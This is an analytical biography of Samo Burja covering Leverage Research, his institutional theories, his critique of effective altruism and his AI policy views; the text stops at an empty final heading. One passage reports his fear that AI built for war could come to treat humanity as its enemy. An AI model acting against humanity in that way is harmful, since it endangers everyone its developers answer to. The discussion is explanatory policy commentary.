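# Samo Burja on rationalist and effective altruist institutions

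## Burja's years at Leverage Research and his ties to the rationalists

Samo Burja is a Slovenian political scientist who studies why some institutions work and last while most do not. He founded Bismarck Analysis, which sells research on companies, governments and industries, and he edits Palladium, a magazine about governance and society. He is best known for great founder theory, his view that the rare people who build lasting institutions do the most to shape history. Between 2020 and 2023 he was also a fellow at the Long Now Foundation, where he studied what lets an institution survive for hundreds or thousands of years, according to the guest biography for *Samo Burja*, an episode of the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold. Before most of this, he worked at Leverage Research, an organization in Oakland, California, that developed alongside the rationalist community and effective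 altruism, two movements he has since commented on.

The rationalist community is a network that grew around the forum LessWrong and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and it focuses on better reasoning and the risks from advanced AI. Oliver Habryka, whose team now runs LessWrong, gives a rough history of the forum on the *Filan Cabinet* podcast. By his account, Yudkowsky first posted his essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog he ran with the economist Robin Hanson, and founded LessWrong after the essays had outgrown the blog. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and it has become a major source of money and people for AI safety work.

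The rationalist and effective altruist (EA) movements are distinct, but they share members and donors. The article *Rationalist community* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the technology founders who have backed rationalist institutions or figures, and Moskovitz and Tallinn are also large EA donors. Nevin Freeman's career, which Lydia Laurenson (2026) traces in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, is typical of how people moved among these groups. Freeman was studying transportation engineering to do something about climate change when an article led him to LessWrong. He then took a fellowship at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later gave half his salary to people working on AI, and eventually became Leverage's fifth employee.

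Neoreaction, a third current relevant to Burja's biography, was an online right-wing movement critical of democracy. It overlapped with the rationalist community in the 2010s, more through acquaintance and shared forums than through doctrine, and Yudkowsky publicly rejected the movement.

### Leverage 1.0

Geoff Anders, who earned a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University, founded Leverage Research in 2011. People who know its history call the organization of 2011 to 2019 Leverage 1.0 to distinguish it from the much smaller one that now uses the name. Anders told early donors that the world's most entrenched problems persisted mainly because of a lack of insight into human behavior, not a lack of money, ambition or technology. His plan, which he had drawn as a diagram of about ten connected boxes, was to settle the questions of philosophy, use the answers to understand individual minds,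 use that to understand groups and societies, and only then choose interventions and gather the people and resources to carry them out.

The psychological step took up most of the organization's effort. Anders's Connection Theory held that people have a small number of basic goals and act to achieve them, so changing someone's beliefs about those goals should change their behavior. Researchers drew box-and-arrow diagrams of their own beliefs and tried to "debug" them. They hoped that a better understanding of people would make the researchers themselves more capable, which would in turn improve their understanding of people. Leverage Research (2023), in a draft of its own history, calls this a "stealth attempt to pull off the human self-improvement cycle."

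Tallinn gave the first $100,000 after Anders pitched him in a New York hotel room, and Thiel followed with several hundred thousand more. By its own estimate, Leverage 1.0 spent $3.8 million over eight and a half years, excluding its for-profit companies, used 140 person-years of work and had 45 people at its peak. That is a small sum for a group of that size. Its results are much harder to assess, because Leverage never made publication a priority and kept patchy records. When the later organization wanted to write up its old work on argument mapping, it had to reconstruct the research from memories, interviews and more than forty documents.

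Leverage helped to build effective altruism before the movement had central institutions. It set up a network of local groups called THINK and hosted the first EA conference at its house in 2013. Participants included Thiel and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Laurenson calls this event EA Global, which seems to be a mistake. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2018 and then joined Leverage, wrote in 2019 that the 2013 and 2014 gatherings were the EA Summits, and that Leverage afterwards handed the conferences over to CEA.

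Leverage decided early not to work on AI, the subject that came to dominate both the rationalist and effective altruist movements. In its exploratory phase, which ran until June 2014, it considered work on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) and rejected it as too risky. It also rejected work on drugs to raise intelligence, because they were unlikely to work soon. Burja arrived the year after this phase ended, so the AI decision was probably not his. He spent his Leverage years in a group that took AI risk seriously and did no AI research.

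Leverage's relations with the rest of EA went bad, and the parties give very different reasons. Leverage Research blames competition for talent. It cites the Pareto Fellowship, a CEA summer program to which it contributed staff time and from which it hired 4 of the 18 fellows. A former fellow who commented on an anonymous 2021 post, *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, recalled not knowing that Leverage was involved in the program. Hesketh-Rowe apologized on Leverage's behalf for an approach that had been "too adversarial" and for unilateral attempts to build the movement when other organizations would not. Habryka, who interned at Leverage and later worked at CEA, alleges that Leverage placed spies in other organizations, tried to take over CEA, and lied about it.

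### How far to trust the main account

Nearly everything on record about Burja's place in Leverage comes from Laurenson's history. She had access that nobody else has had, including sixteen recorded interviews with Anders. Two professional fact-checkers and a lawyer reviewed the text, and none of its subjects saw it before publication. Laurenson discloses that she is a friend of several former employees, one of them a principal source. In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'*, she says she withdrew the piece from *New York Magazine* because she did not think a version published there could avoid "a subtle hostility towards Leverage." The magazine had not yet begun its own fact-check, and Laurenson hired and managed the checkers herself.

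The funding is the most contentious issue. Laurenson accepted $35,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and put her costs at $15,000 at most. Tallinn, whose money finances the fund, was Leverage's first large donor. On these grounds, the journalist David Z. Morris calls the result "paid propaganda" in *Crying Through the Walls*. Laurenson replies that, as far as she knows, she has never dealt with Tallinn, and that she was told he neither oversees nor administers the program that made the grant. Leverage also lists the fund among its donors for 2018 to 2020.

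"Propaganda" is too strong a word for Laurenson's history, which reports breakdowns, secrecy and former employees who call the organization's internal inquiry a whitewash. Morris himself relies on it for his most serious charge, that neoreactionaries were well entrenched at Leverage. Habryka's complaint is more useful, because he grants that almost everything in the history is literally true and objects to what is missing, above all Leverage's conduct toward CEA. The omission is real. Laurenson mentions that a CEA employee moved into Leverage's building in 2014 and later changed employers, but she draws no conclusion from it. Habryka is not neutral either, since Leverage Research says that in 2021 he told people privately that he did not want funders he considered rationalist to support the organization. Laurenson is a reasonable source for dates, titles and who did what, but her sense of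 what was important should be treated with more care.

### Burja's part

Burja joined Leverage in 2015, in his twenties. He grew up in the former Yugoslavia, lived through its collapse, and wanted to study what keeps societies stable. Laurenson presents him as a clear example of Leverage's taste for people with differing views, and reports that he was already involved with neoreaction when he arrived. She does not describe the involvement or quote anything he wrote for the movement, so her account supports an association but gives little evidence of his opinions, then or now. She also reports that Leverage hired more neoreactionaries over time, and that they and some of their colleagues irritated each other.

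Burja had begun work on great founder theory before he came to Leverage. Hesketh-Rowe describes the theory as an account of how exceptional people extend their reach through organizations. At Leverage he created a research group that became the Sociology department. She says Leverage's sociology covered group dynamics, past civilizations and institutions, which are largely the subjects Burja has written about since. She also says that people at Leverage were more skeptical of mainstream institutions than those in EA generally, used quantitative models less, and gave more weight to group dynamics and power. On each of these points Burja was closer to Leverage than to EA.

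Burja was one of four people at Leverage who held the title of "master." The others were a visiting teacher of bodywork (a form of therapeutic touch), a man who developed his own school of meditation, and Anders. The title had no clear definition but carried a good deal of status, and one former employee told Laurenson that this made it difficult to give critical feedback to the people who held it.

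Leverage had also promised to produce masters. Anders needed to show technology investors a return on a nonprofit research program, and he reasoned that venture capitalists believe in talent above all. In 2015 his team created Paradigm Academy, a company that would train people to excel and then take a share of their future income. At a fundraising meeting in 2017, Anders promised Thiel that within three years Leverage would either recruit ten people who excelled at a discipline or produce ten with its psychological tools. Freeman recalls that the plan was based on the question of how Elon Musk could run several enormously ambitious companies when most founders struggle with one dull one. They settled on personality as the answer and supposed that it could be taught.

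Leverage never completed the three years. In any case, the four people known to have held the title are weak evidence that the training worked, since Burja and the bodywork teacher already had their specialties when they arrived and Anders had devised Connection Theory before Leverage existed. Burja's own subject also assumed that a few exceptional people matter enormously, but it did not depend on the belief that a course of introspection could produce them.

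### The end of Leverage 1.0 and what came out of it

In 2018 the psychology teams moved into what Leverage now calls intention research, an attempt to study effects that people seemed to have on one another below conscious awareness. Some researchers came to fear that colleagues were passing harmful mental contents to them, and a few used the word "demons." Cooperation between the teams broke down. On June 30, 2019, Anders called everyone together, said that the project "had ceased to fulfill its function," and took down the staff photographs that had charted the organization's structure on the wall. Most people had a month's notice.

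Hesketh-Rowe, writing that same year, attributed the restructuring to coordination problems between teams that had grown apart. The psychological side became widely known only in 2021, when a former researcher, Zoe Curzi, published an essay about lasting distress from her time there. Leverage disputes much of her account, but its own inquiry estimated that three to five of about forty-five people had very negative experiences. In its draft history, Leverage now names three causes of the collapse, each of which it considers necessary: a founder with little skill at management, teams that stopped cooperating, and the intention research. It also concedes that it could not coordinate fewer than fifty people, even though it had explicitly studied coordination. Laurenson does not say what Burja's department thought of this or whether anyone asked for its view.

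The staff scattered. Anders kept the name and turned Leverage Research into a small institute for the history and practice of science, which the Thiel Foundation agreed to support with $135,000 a year. Freeman runs Reserve, a cryptocurrency company that he and colleagues had started inside Leverage, hoping it would fund the rest of the organization. Many of the psychology researchers became private coaches.

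Two of the neoreactionary employees, Wolf Tivy and Jonah Bennett, founded Palladium before the breakup, while they worked at Leverage. Burja later came to lead it. The Manifold biography lists him as chair of the editorial board from 2024, and Laurenson calls him editor-in-chief. Laurenson describes Palladium as a right-wing magazine, while the Manifold biography calls it "non-partisan."

Burja created Bismarck Analysis. He said in 2026 that the firm had been following its approach for seven or eight years, so it appears to have begun around 2018 or 2019, near the end of Leverage 1.0. The firm is named after Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who unified Germany. In From the New World's *Samo Burja Transcript*, Burja praises Bismarck for seeing the world as it was and doing the best he could with that.

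Laurenson's history contains no account by Burja of his work at Leverage, so his side has to come from what he says about his purposes. The best source is *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution*, the first episode of the 2026 podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, in which his old colleague Freeman interviews him. Asked why he founded Bismarck, Burja did not mention Leverage. He answered that "people were under-investigating the institutional landscape of society," by which he meant the people and organizations that shape the world and how well those organizations work. The firm was also a way to pay for case studies, which he thinks the social sciences need because they still lack "the right paradigm of research." Anders had said much the same of psychology, that it was not yet a real science but could become one. Burja may have picked up this view at Leverage, or he may have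 felt at home there because he already held it.

Freeman remembered that when they first met, Burja's Twitter page had a drawing of the Great Filter. This is Hanson's idea that something must stop life from spreading through the universe, since we see no sign of other civilizations, and that the obstacle may still lie ahead of humanity. Rationalists often discuss the idea, and Burja said on *Buying Into the Singularity* that it had been a central question for him. He now gives the present civilization about a 30 percent chance of reaching the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. He thinks it could fail in several ways, including through catastrophic misuse of early AI. He spends more time on an older kind of failure, in which politics, the economy and society decay until people lose the knowledge that kept their technology going.

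## Burja's test of an institution and his verdict on effective altruism

Burja thinks that institutions carry the knowledge behind a civilization's technology and that few of them work well, so he fears that a civilization can lose this knowledge. He developed the argument in essays, several of which he posted on LessWrong, and gathered it in *Great Founder Theory*, a manuscript he released in 2020. The title plays on the "great man" theory of history, which credits generals, kings and other outstanding individuals with changing the course of events. Burja credits individuals too, but he told From the New World that they have much more room to change society when they redesign how an army is commanded than when they fight a particular battle. He calls such a design a social technology and thinks it can last a thousand years. His example is Roman law, which still shapes the civil codes of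 continental Europe.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Great Founder Theory* argued that individuals matter because of chance. Small events change who conceives a child and when, so none of us would exist if Genghis Khan's parents had waited an hour. The commenter added that broad forces may set the conditions, but it could still matter a good deal which people act within them. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks individuals never matter, but it gives little support to a theory about founders in particular, since a peasant's bedtime could change history in the same way. Burja needs the stronger claim that founders achieve some of what they aim for. He makes that claim, but adds that founders don't plan all of their effects on society.

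### Why functional institutions are rare

Burja thinks that very few organizations do the job they are supposed to do, and that those few are about ten times better than their competitors. He calls them functional institutions and describes most of the others as "bad Xerox copies." He does not blame people for copying, because most attempts at something new turn out worse than what they replace, and nearly everyone learns by imitation, from riding a bicycle to running an office. In his view, the few functional institutions support all the rest, partly by giving them something to copy and partly by producing far more than their share. One example is the NASA of the Moon landings, which he sees as a Second World War project carried out after the war by people who had learned in the military how a large organization works.

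Copies of an institution go wrong because the reasons it works can be hidden, even from its own staff. Burja told From the New World that these reasons may have little to do with what the members believe. The same ignorance makes institutions hard to repair. When conditions change and the founders have gone, hardly anyone knows what the institution should become, and he doubts that many people in 2010 could have said what to do with Yahoo. Some employees also come to benefit from keeping each procedure. The institution still attracts money and talent, so it may look healthy from outside.

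This account is persuasive about how institutions decay. Burja gives less support for his claim that functional institutions are rare, relying on how strongly a good organization stands out when one meets it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Functional Institutions are the Exception*, where he makes the claim, raised the question of rigor and thought it reasonable to ask that any such post could be turned into something that would pass review. Burja conceded that the essay was "quite compressed" and said the books and articles it linked to were necessary reading, but he disagreed about the best style for such writing. His reply means that the claim has to rest on his case studies. A case study can show how one institution works, but to show that most do not work, someone would have to pick institutions without knowing beforehand how well they had done, which Burja does not seem to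 have tried.

### Bureaucracy, power and succession

In Burja's view, the purpose of a bureaucracy is to save a competent person's time. A founder who cannot do all the work, and cannot find enough people with both the skill and the right aims, writes procedures that let ordinary employees produce an acceptable result. On this view, it is fine for employees to follow a script as long as someone above them understands the procedures well enough to change them. Political scientists have generally described bureaucracies as less deliberately designed. James Q. Wilson argues in *Bureaucracy* that legislatures, professions, interest groups and the daily pressures of the work shape agencies, and that often no single person designed or controls them. Burja's definition suits a company whose founder is still in charge, but is a poor description of a government department that successive legislatures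 have amended.

Who can change the procedures depends on who holds power, and Burja distinguishes owned power from borrowed power. Owned power, such as a person's skill, wealth or loyal allies, is hard to take away. Borrowed power comes with an office or a grant, and whoever gave it can withdraw it. Bismarck, after whom Burja named his firm, held borrowed power as chancellor. He ran Germany for almost two decades, but the emperor could dismiss him, and a new emperor forced him out in 1890.

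Bismarck's fall also illustrates the succession problem. An institution has to pass on both the power to run it and the skill to run it well, and it can easily pass on one without the other. Burja told From the New World that Germany has never again had a foreign policy as good as Bismarck's. If he is right, Bismarck's successors inherited his office without his skill.

Burja's example of success is Kongō Gumi, a Japanese construction firm founded in 578. The owning family would adopt a son-in-law, train him as an apprentice and eventually give him the company, so the heir knew the craft. Burja calls a body of knowledge a living tradition if its founders still practice it or have passed it on to people who understand it. Books and rules are not enough, because successors also need ways to check whether they are doing the work correctly. Kongō Gumi's method had limits. After more than fourteen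 centuries, debt ended the family's independence in 2006, when a larger builder took over the firm.

### Live players and the problem of hindsight

Burja coined the terms "live player" and "dead player" in 2017. A live player is a person or tightly coordinated group able to do things it has not done before, while a dead player works from a script. A dead player can still function well. Burja told Freeman on *Buying Into the Singularity* that Samsung is probably not a live player but is a fairly functional institution in most of its divisions. A company that follows a good recipe for generating electricity can do very well until the recipe stops working. Burja also said that a live player may be doing harm, so the term is not moral praise.

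In the first episode of *Live Players* (2023), the podcast he began with the investor Erik Torenberg, Burja used Arnold Schwarzenegger to explain the idea of a live player. Schwarzenegger was a champion bodybuilder, then one of the biggest film stars, then governor of California. Those three jobs don't form an established career path, and a person who could only repeat what had worked in bodybuilding would have failed in film. The episode also treats Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a live player and compares him with Thiel and Elon Musk. It came out a week after Altman got his job back from the board that had dismissed him. In 2026, Burja again named Altman and Musk as live players.

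Burja told Freeman that he decides whether someone is a live player by looking for "successful strategic pivots" in their track record. He said new ideas usually fail, so repeated success in very different fields is a strong signal. To assess institutions, his firm also interviews people who work closely with them and hires industry specialists.

The obvious objection is that Burja identifies live players in hindsight. Suppose 10,000 ambitious people each make three bold changes of direction, and each change has a one-in-ten chance of working by luck alone. About ten of them will succeed all three times, and their records will look just like those of live players. Burja's demand for success in different fields helps, since luck in one market does not carry over to another, but money and fame do. For example, nearly every voter already knew who Schwarzenegger was when he ran for governor.

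Burja accepts some of this. He said on *Buying Into the Singularity* that an observer cannot always identify live players, because new ones have too little history to judge. He had also told *From the New World* that innovators go unrecognized until they succeed, because there is nothing to compare them to. If so, his test works worst on the people one would most like to find early, such as the founder of a new AI safety organization with no results yet.

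A better test would use predictions. On the same podcast, Freeman described a planned investment fund that would record analysts' public calls in real time, including any they later delete, and give more weight to analysts with good records. Burja thought this would greatly improve investment decisions. Someone could track Burja's judgments about live players in the same way. Until then, the concept is more useful for describing past careers than for predicting future ones.

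### What he says about effective altruism and Anthropic

Burja made his fullest known statement about effective altruism in 2026 on *Buying Into the Singularity*, during a conversation about water. Freeman asked him who was responsible for the belief that data centers use up the water supply, which Burja considers false. He attributed it partly to journalists who like a good story and partly to a feeling that mild lies to the public are acceptable in a good cause. He said the trouble with that ethic is that everyone believes their own cause is good.

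This reminded him of one of his "rare problems" with Anthropic, which he also called "a very admirable company." He summarized its thesis as the claim that if good people do not build AI, bad people will, and replied that "everyone thinks they're the good people." He argued that a shared moral philosophy is weak evidence of character because any sufficiently intelligent person can profess one persuasively. He drew a comparison with early Christians, who believed that converts from paganism were simply better people, which most people in the West no longer believe. He granted that a change of doctrine can do real good, citing the end of human sacrifice in some places, but held that people must still check whether a particular person is reliable.

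Burja then said his argument had become "a very deep critique" of the whole effective altruist movement. He had liked the movement, spoken at one of its conferences and taken part in small ways, and he still admires many of its aims. He objected to an unstated assumption that its members seldom question, which from the context is that people who share their philosophy can be trusted. He said this leads members to trust one another too readily and to fail to trust the right people outside the group. Nothing in his statement suggests that he once supported EA and later turned against it.

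Sam Bankman-Fried's case gives some support to the first half of this criticism, although Burja did not mention him. Bankman-Fried professed effective altruism, became one of its largest donors, and in 2023 was convicted of fraud over the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. However, large investment firms with no attachment to EA also trusted him, so a shared philosophy cannot fully explain why people did. The second half is harder to test, because nobody records the good advisers and employees a movement failed to trust.

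Anthropic's public case for itself is also narrower than Burja's summary. The company argues that powerful AI is probably coming regardless, so it is better for safety-focused developers to be in the lead. One can believe this without thinking that Anthropic's staff are better people than their rivals. But Burja's objection still applies when someone has to judge which developers really focus on safety and whether they will keep doing so under pressure.

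Burja takes what people profess very seriously as a way to predict what they will attempt. He believes that George Soros really was pursuing the open society he wrote about, and he warned Freeman that anyone who sees the AI companies as a cynical plot to make money will predict their behavior badly. This is consistent with his test, because he denies only that a group's stated philosophy shows whom to rely on. An effective altruist could accept all of this and keep every part of the philosophy, but would hire, make grants and choose allies differently.

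Burja even gives shared belief much of the credit for the existence of these companies. On *Buying Into the Singularity*, he said OpenAI began as almost an "anyone-but-Demis Hassabis alliance," referring to the head of Google DeepMind, and called Anthropic "the not-Sam Altman company." Neither looked like an obvious bet in its early years, but he thinks their founders could start them because the worldview was compelling and Silicon Valley is fairly good at funding new ideas. He also said that "someone at Anthropic is a live player," judging by how often the company adjusts its course, but he did not say who. This is a weaker finding than his verdict on Altman because he infers it from the company's conduct.

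Burja would rather rely on AI companies' dependence on others than on good character. He agreed with Freeman that competition leaves each company little room to act alone, and added that staff who move between companies take secrets with them. The companies also depend on Nvidia for chips, Nvidia depends on TSMC to manufacture them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Burja thinks a single company led by a live player might advance about as fast as the whole competing industry does, with far less to restrain it. He doubted that most people, himself included, could stay sane while believing they were deciding the future of the universe.

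### Organizations he has not judged

Burja does not appear to have said publicly whether he considers the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, functional, or whether he sees them as live or dead players. His closest comment on MIRI in the 2026 interview was about an old forecast from its founder's circle, not about how well the institute works. Yudkowsky's circle used to imagine a small team creating a "brain in a box" that would rapidly improve itself. Burja said that Anthropic believes in something similar, "a brain in a data center," because it expects automated researchers to discover better designs.

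Burja has also criticized a habit of thought common among rationalists, without naming them. The outside view means judging a case by how similar cases have gone, and the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case itself. In a comment on LessWrong, he wrote that people who develop the outside view and neglect the inside view often fail to act on what they know. The remark fits his interest in live players, who by his definition do things without close precedent.

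His theory raises questions about these organizations, especially about their funding. *Billionaire philanthropy part 7 donor discretion*, an essay on the EA Forum, observes that a few donors, formerly Bankman-Fried and now Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, control much of the available funding. By Burja's definition, a charity that depends on one such donor has borrowed power. Even if it is run very well, it may have to change its plans when the donor does. This follows from Burja's concepts, but he has not said it of any EA organization.

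### How this differs from the "institutional critique"

Philosophers' "institutional critique" of effective altruism is that EA neglects systemic change, because it directs people toward the good that one donation or one career can do and away from the political and economic arrangements that cause suffering. The critique has little to do with how EA organizations are run. The philosopher Alice Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, traces the movement's origins to consequentialism, the theory that judges actions by their results. She complains that most of the movement's defenders act as if they had no serious critics, and expect skeptics to be content while effective altruists fine-tune their practice. Effective altruists usually reply that their principles allow political reform, and that they would support it wherever it did the most good.

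That reply does not address Burja's objection. A movement that put all its money into systemic change could still trust people because they share its philosophy, and becoming an excellent judge of character would not necessarily lead it to fund anything besides mosquito nets. Crary and Burja agree that effective altruists leave something important unexamined. The essay on donor discretion suggests that the philosophers' complaint has had so little effect partly because wealthy donors tend to favor the views and practices that brought them success. If so, donors should find Burja's complaint easier to accept, because they could address it by choosing people more carefully, without changing the system in which they made their money.

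### Whether anyone can train exceptional founders

In the first episode of *Live Players*, Burja and Torenberg discussed a "Live Players Academy", which would try to produce more of the rare people on whom Burja thinks so much depends. Leverage 1.0 had already attempted something similar when it promised Thiel ten masters within three years. Burja has not publicly drawn a lesson from that attempt, so what follows is an inference from his theory and Leverage's record.

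Leverage gives reason to doubt this hope, because it fell apart despite having patient donors, ambitious recruits and Burja's own department for the study of institutions. Burja's account of living traditions suggests an explanation. The heir at Kongō Gumi learned from a man who already ran the firm, whereas Leverage relied on psychology and had no proven manager for people to learn from.

Such training may still be possible, since Leverage never finished its program and several former members went on to run organizations of their own. But Leverage recruited unusually driven people, and nobody knows what they would have done without it. A fellowship that picks promising young people and later cites their careers as evidence that it works has the same problem, unless it also tracks the applicants it nearly accepted.

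## Burja on AI policy and the influence of effective altruists

Burja thinks effective altruists could come to dominate the US government's work on AI, and he wants to limit their share of it without shutting them out. He said this most clearly in *AI Live Players*, a 2024 interview with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. When Labenz asked what he would advise the next president, Burja suggested an AI version of DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds speculative research, and added, "don't just hire all the EAs." He said that Holden Karnofsky, then-RAND Corporation head Jason Matheny and the rest of the "EA royalty" could have a few program directors there but should not appoint all of them.

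Burja would let effective altruists fill up to half the posts. He would set the same limit for e/acc, a loose movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. He joked that even the Manhattan Project could be half Marxist. His main reason for limiting effective altruists is loyalty. Utilitarians are supposed to care about people everywhere and in the far future, so he considers them usually friendly to the United States but "not fundamentally patriotic."

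He also raised a good objection to this reasoning. He said that patriots can be foolish, and that in Imperial Japan it was unpatriotic to suggest that the country might lose a war with the United States. Since Burja wants to avoid an arms race with China, he has some reason to value officials who care about people abroad. The cap makes more sense as a protection against shared error, because if an agency were full of people who expected the same catastrophe, few of them would question the forecast.

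His advice is about influence through staff, but he also credits the rationalists with influence through ideas. He told Labenz that Yudkowsky had scared some mathematicians into working on AI. He expects only modest or decent progress from them, because he thinks curiosity makes better scientists than terror. He does not appear to have said how much influence EA money buys, or to have published in Bismarck Brief, Palladium or elsewhere an overall estimate of the movement's effect on AI policy.

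### What he fears from AI

Burja worries that AI could cause human extinction mainly through its military use. He thinks developers who build AI for war will train it to win adversarial contests and will neglect safety, so they could produce an agent that treats humanity as its enemy. He called Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, "a Pentagon pitch deck" and complained that AI safety people had made fun of this scenario for decades.

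He is less convinced by the problem of alignment, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. When he mentioned it to Labenz, he added "assuming that is a coherent problem." Palladium has published a much darker view by Tivy (2023), Burja's former Leverage colleague. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* argues that artificial general intelligence would "probably kill us all," but the essay does not show what Burja believes. Turpentine, the network behind *Live Players*, lists AI existential risk among the topics of a December 20, 2023 episode. The chapter titles are about ancient societies, population decline and fertility, and the listing does not include Burja's views on AI.

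His fullest argument about AI strategy is a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had earlier worked at Bankman-Fried's grantmaking fund. As Labenz summarized Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would deny China chips, bring the AI companies and the security agencies together, use its lead to solve alignment, and then offer China a share of the benefits. Burja answered the steps in reverse order:

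- China would not believe the offer. The United States let Germany and Japan rebuild after 1945 because it needed them against the Soviet Union, and it has no such reason to enrich China.
- "Who is we?" he asked of the claim that "we" would solve alignment. He doubted that government committees would reach an accurate scientific understanding of the problem and act on it.
- Securing American AI against China would mean securing it against American citizens too. Someone would leak, and the government would have to censor the internet to contain the leak.

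Burja conceded that slowing China might make sense if superintelligence were five years away, but he offered to bet that it was not, and said the plan made no sense if it was 20 or 200 years away. His opposition therefore depends partly on this forecast, although his three objections to the steps of the plan do not. In 2024 he could point out that AI agents quickly became incoherent when left to pursue a goal. Agents have become far more capable since, so the forecast is now weaker support for his position.

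### Chips, energy and a special zone

Burja would rather compete with China economically, which he expects to take fifty years. He called the US restrictions on chip exports "too little, too late." He said they might have kept China out of advanced chips around 2010, but now they work as a subsidy for Chinese chipmakers. If Nvidia can sell China only a weakened chip, a Chinese company has to beat only that chip, and China's large technology firms provide enough customers to make the company viable.

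This explains why Chinese firms want to make better chips, but it does not show that they can. The United States and its allies also restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips, and having guaranteed customers does not give Chinese firms those machines. Burja's argument is stronger over the long run, since China can afford to spend heavily on developing its own machines.

As an alternative, Burja proposed that Washington designate one place, probably a port city, as an industrial zone and remove the rules that delay construction there. He told Labenz that TSMC's costs are about 50 percent higher in the United States than in Taiwan, so deregulation alone would not be enough and the government would also have to buy American chips. He warned against following the example of NASA, which spreads its work across the country to protect its budget in Congress.

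By 2025 the plan had become more specific. According to Turpentine's notes for the *Live Players* episode *Why Hardware Is the Way to Win the AI Race*, Burja and Torenberg discussed a zone near San Francisco, with Texas as the second-best location. It would put chip plants, data centers and AI labs close enough together that a 15-minute drive could replace a 15-hour flight. The first customers would be agencies such as the NSA and CIA, which have security reasons to want chips made entirely in America. The notes also describe a large role for data collection, because companies that own phones, sensors and self-driving cars gather information that others lack.

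The emphasis on hardware is a change from 2024, when Burja said the world overvalued computing power and undervalued AI science, and that he would bet on the company with the best scientists over the one with the most chips. The two positions are compatible if science decides which company leads and industry decides which country can keep up, but the later episode gives hardware much more weight. The summary of Jaffee and Burja's June 2026 interview, *Samo Burja on Growth, Energy, and AI*, similarly presents AI as a surge in demand for energy, construction and manufacturing.

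The hardware episode also covers the political risks of automation. AI will probably automate office work first, because digital tasks are easier to train on than physical ones. According to the notes, displaced white-collar workers are more politically dangerous than manual workers because they are better equipped to organize, and they could push for protectionist laws. The notes also raise the possibility of negative growth if AI replaces 95 percent of white-collar work and leaves physical jobs as they are. If this is right, the strongest pressure to restrict AI may eventually come from people who have lost their jobs rather than people worried about extinction. Burja does not draw that conclusion about the safety movement, but it would mean that EA's share of influence over AI policy shrinks over time.

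### The case for evaluations and a slower pace

Safety advocates think the danger is closer than Burja does and that governments can reduce it. David Krueger spent six months helping to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024. He tells Mattila in an interview in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that for now humanity should build other kinds of AI instead of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

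Others begin with more modest measures. Nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, so advocates want developers and outsiders to test it for dangerous abilities before release. They want laws because a company that stops to test can lose ground to one that does not, and because a slower pace would give safety research time to catch up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at first wanted laws to require only disclosure. He writes that early legislation risked imposing pointless requirements while missing the real dangers, so in 2025 Anthropic supported laws that make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Legislators could then use what they learned to write narrower rules.

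Burja accepts one of the main premises of this case. He told Labenz that AI engineering has outrun the theory and that each large training run is an experiment with surprising results. Safety advocates conclude that someone should check the results before the next experiment. Burja instead wants governments to pay for better science, which they could do alongside such checks.

The advocates themselves give public alarm little credit for their influence. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* on the EA Forum that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years." His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act and the export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He added that earlier writing on AI risk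 had influenced many of these people.

Muehlhauser hedges this with "arguably," and as a funder he has an interest in thinking that patient, funded work succeeds. He counts the chip controls as progress, while Burja thinks they helped China. If Muehlhauser is right about the influence and Burja is right about the effect, effective altruists had real influence on one of the most important AI policies of the decade and used it badly. Burja has not said this himself.

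### The OpenAI board

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Commentators often describe this as a failed coup by effective altruists, but two directors' ties to the movement do not establish that effective altruism was the motive. Open Philanthropy had announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which came with a board seat for Karnofsky. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, had once worked for Open Philanthropy, and another, Tasha McCauley, had been a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. But the six-member board needed all four votes, and one came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who was not a figure in the movement.

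According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, the board also offered Amodei the job of CEO or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach places the offers after Altman's reinstatement, which is probably a mistake, since the board no longer needed a CEO by then.

Burja does not appear to have said whether EA was behind Altman's removal. The first episode of *Live Players* discussed Altman and OpenAI soon afterward, but its published summary does not mention EA. In 2024 Burja seemed more concerned about OpenAI's scientists. He said the company had in effect given tenure to the best researchers it could find, and that ChatGPT's success had helped break up this "dream team."

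In Burja's terms, the directors had borrowed power, which came with their office, while Altman had owned power through the loyalty of the staff. That reading fits the outcome well. It is also a reason to doubt that a good charter will restrain an AI company, because the board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last.

### Policy fellowships in Washington

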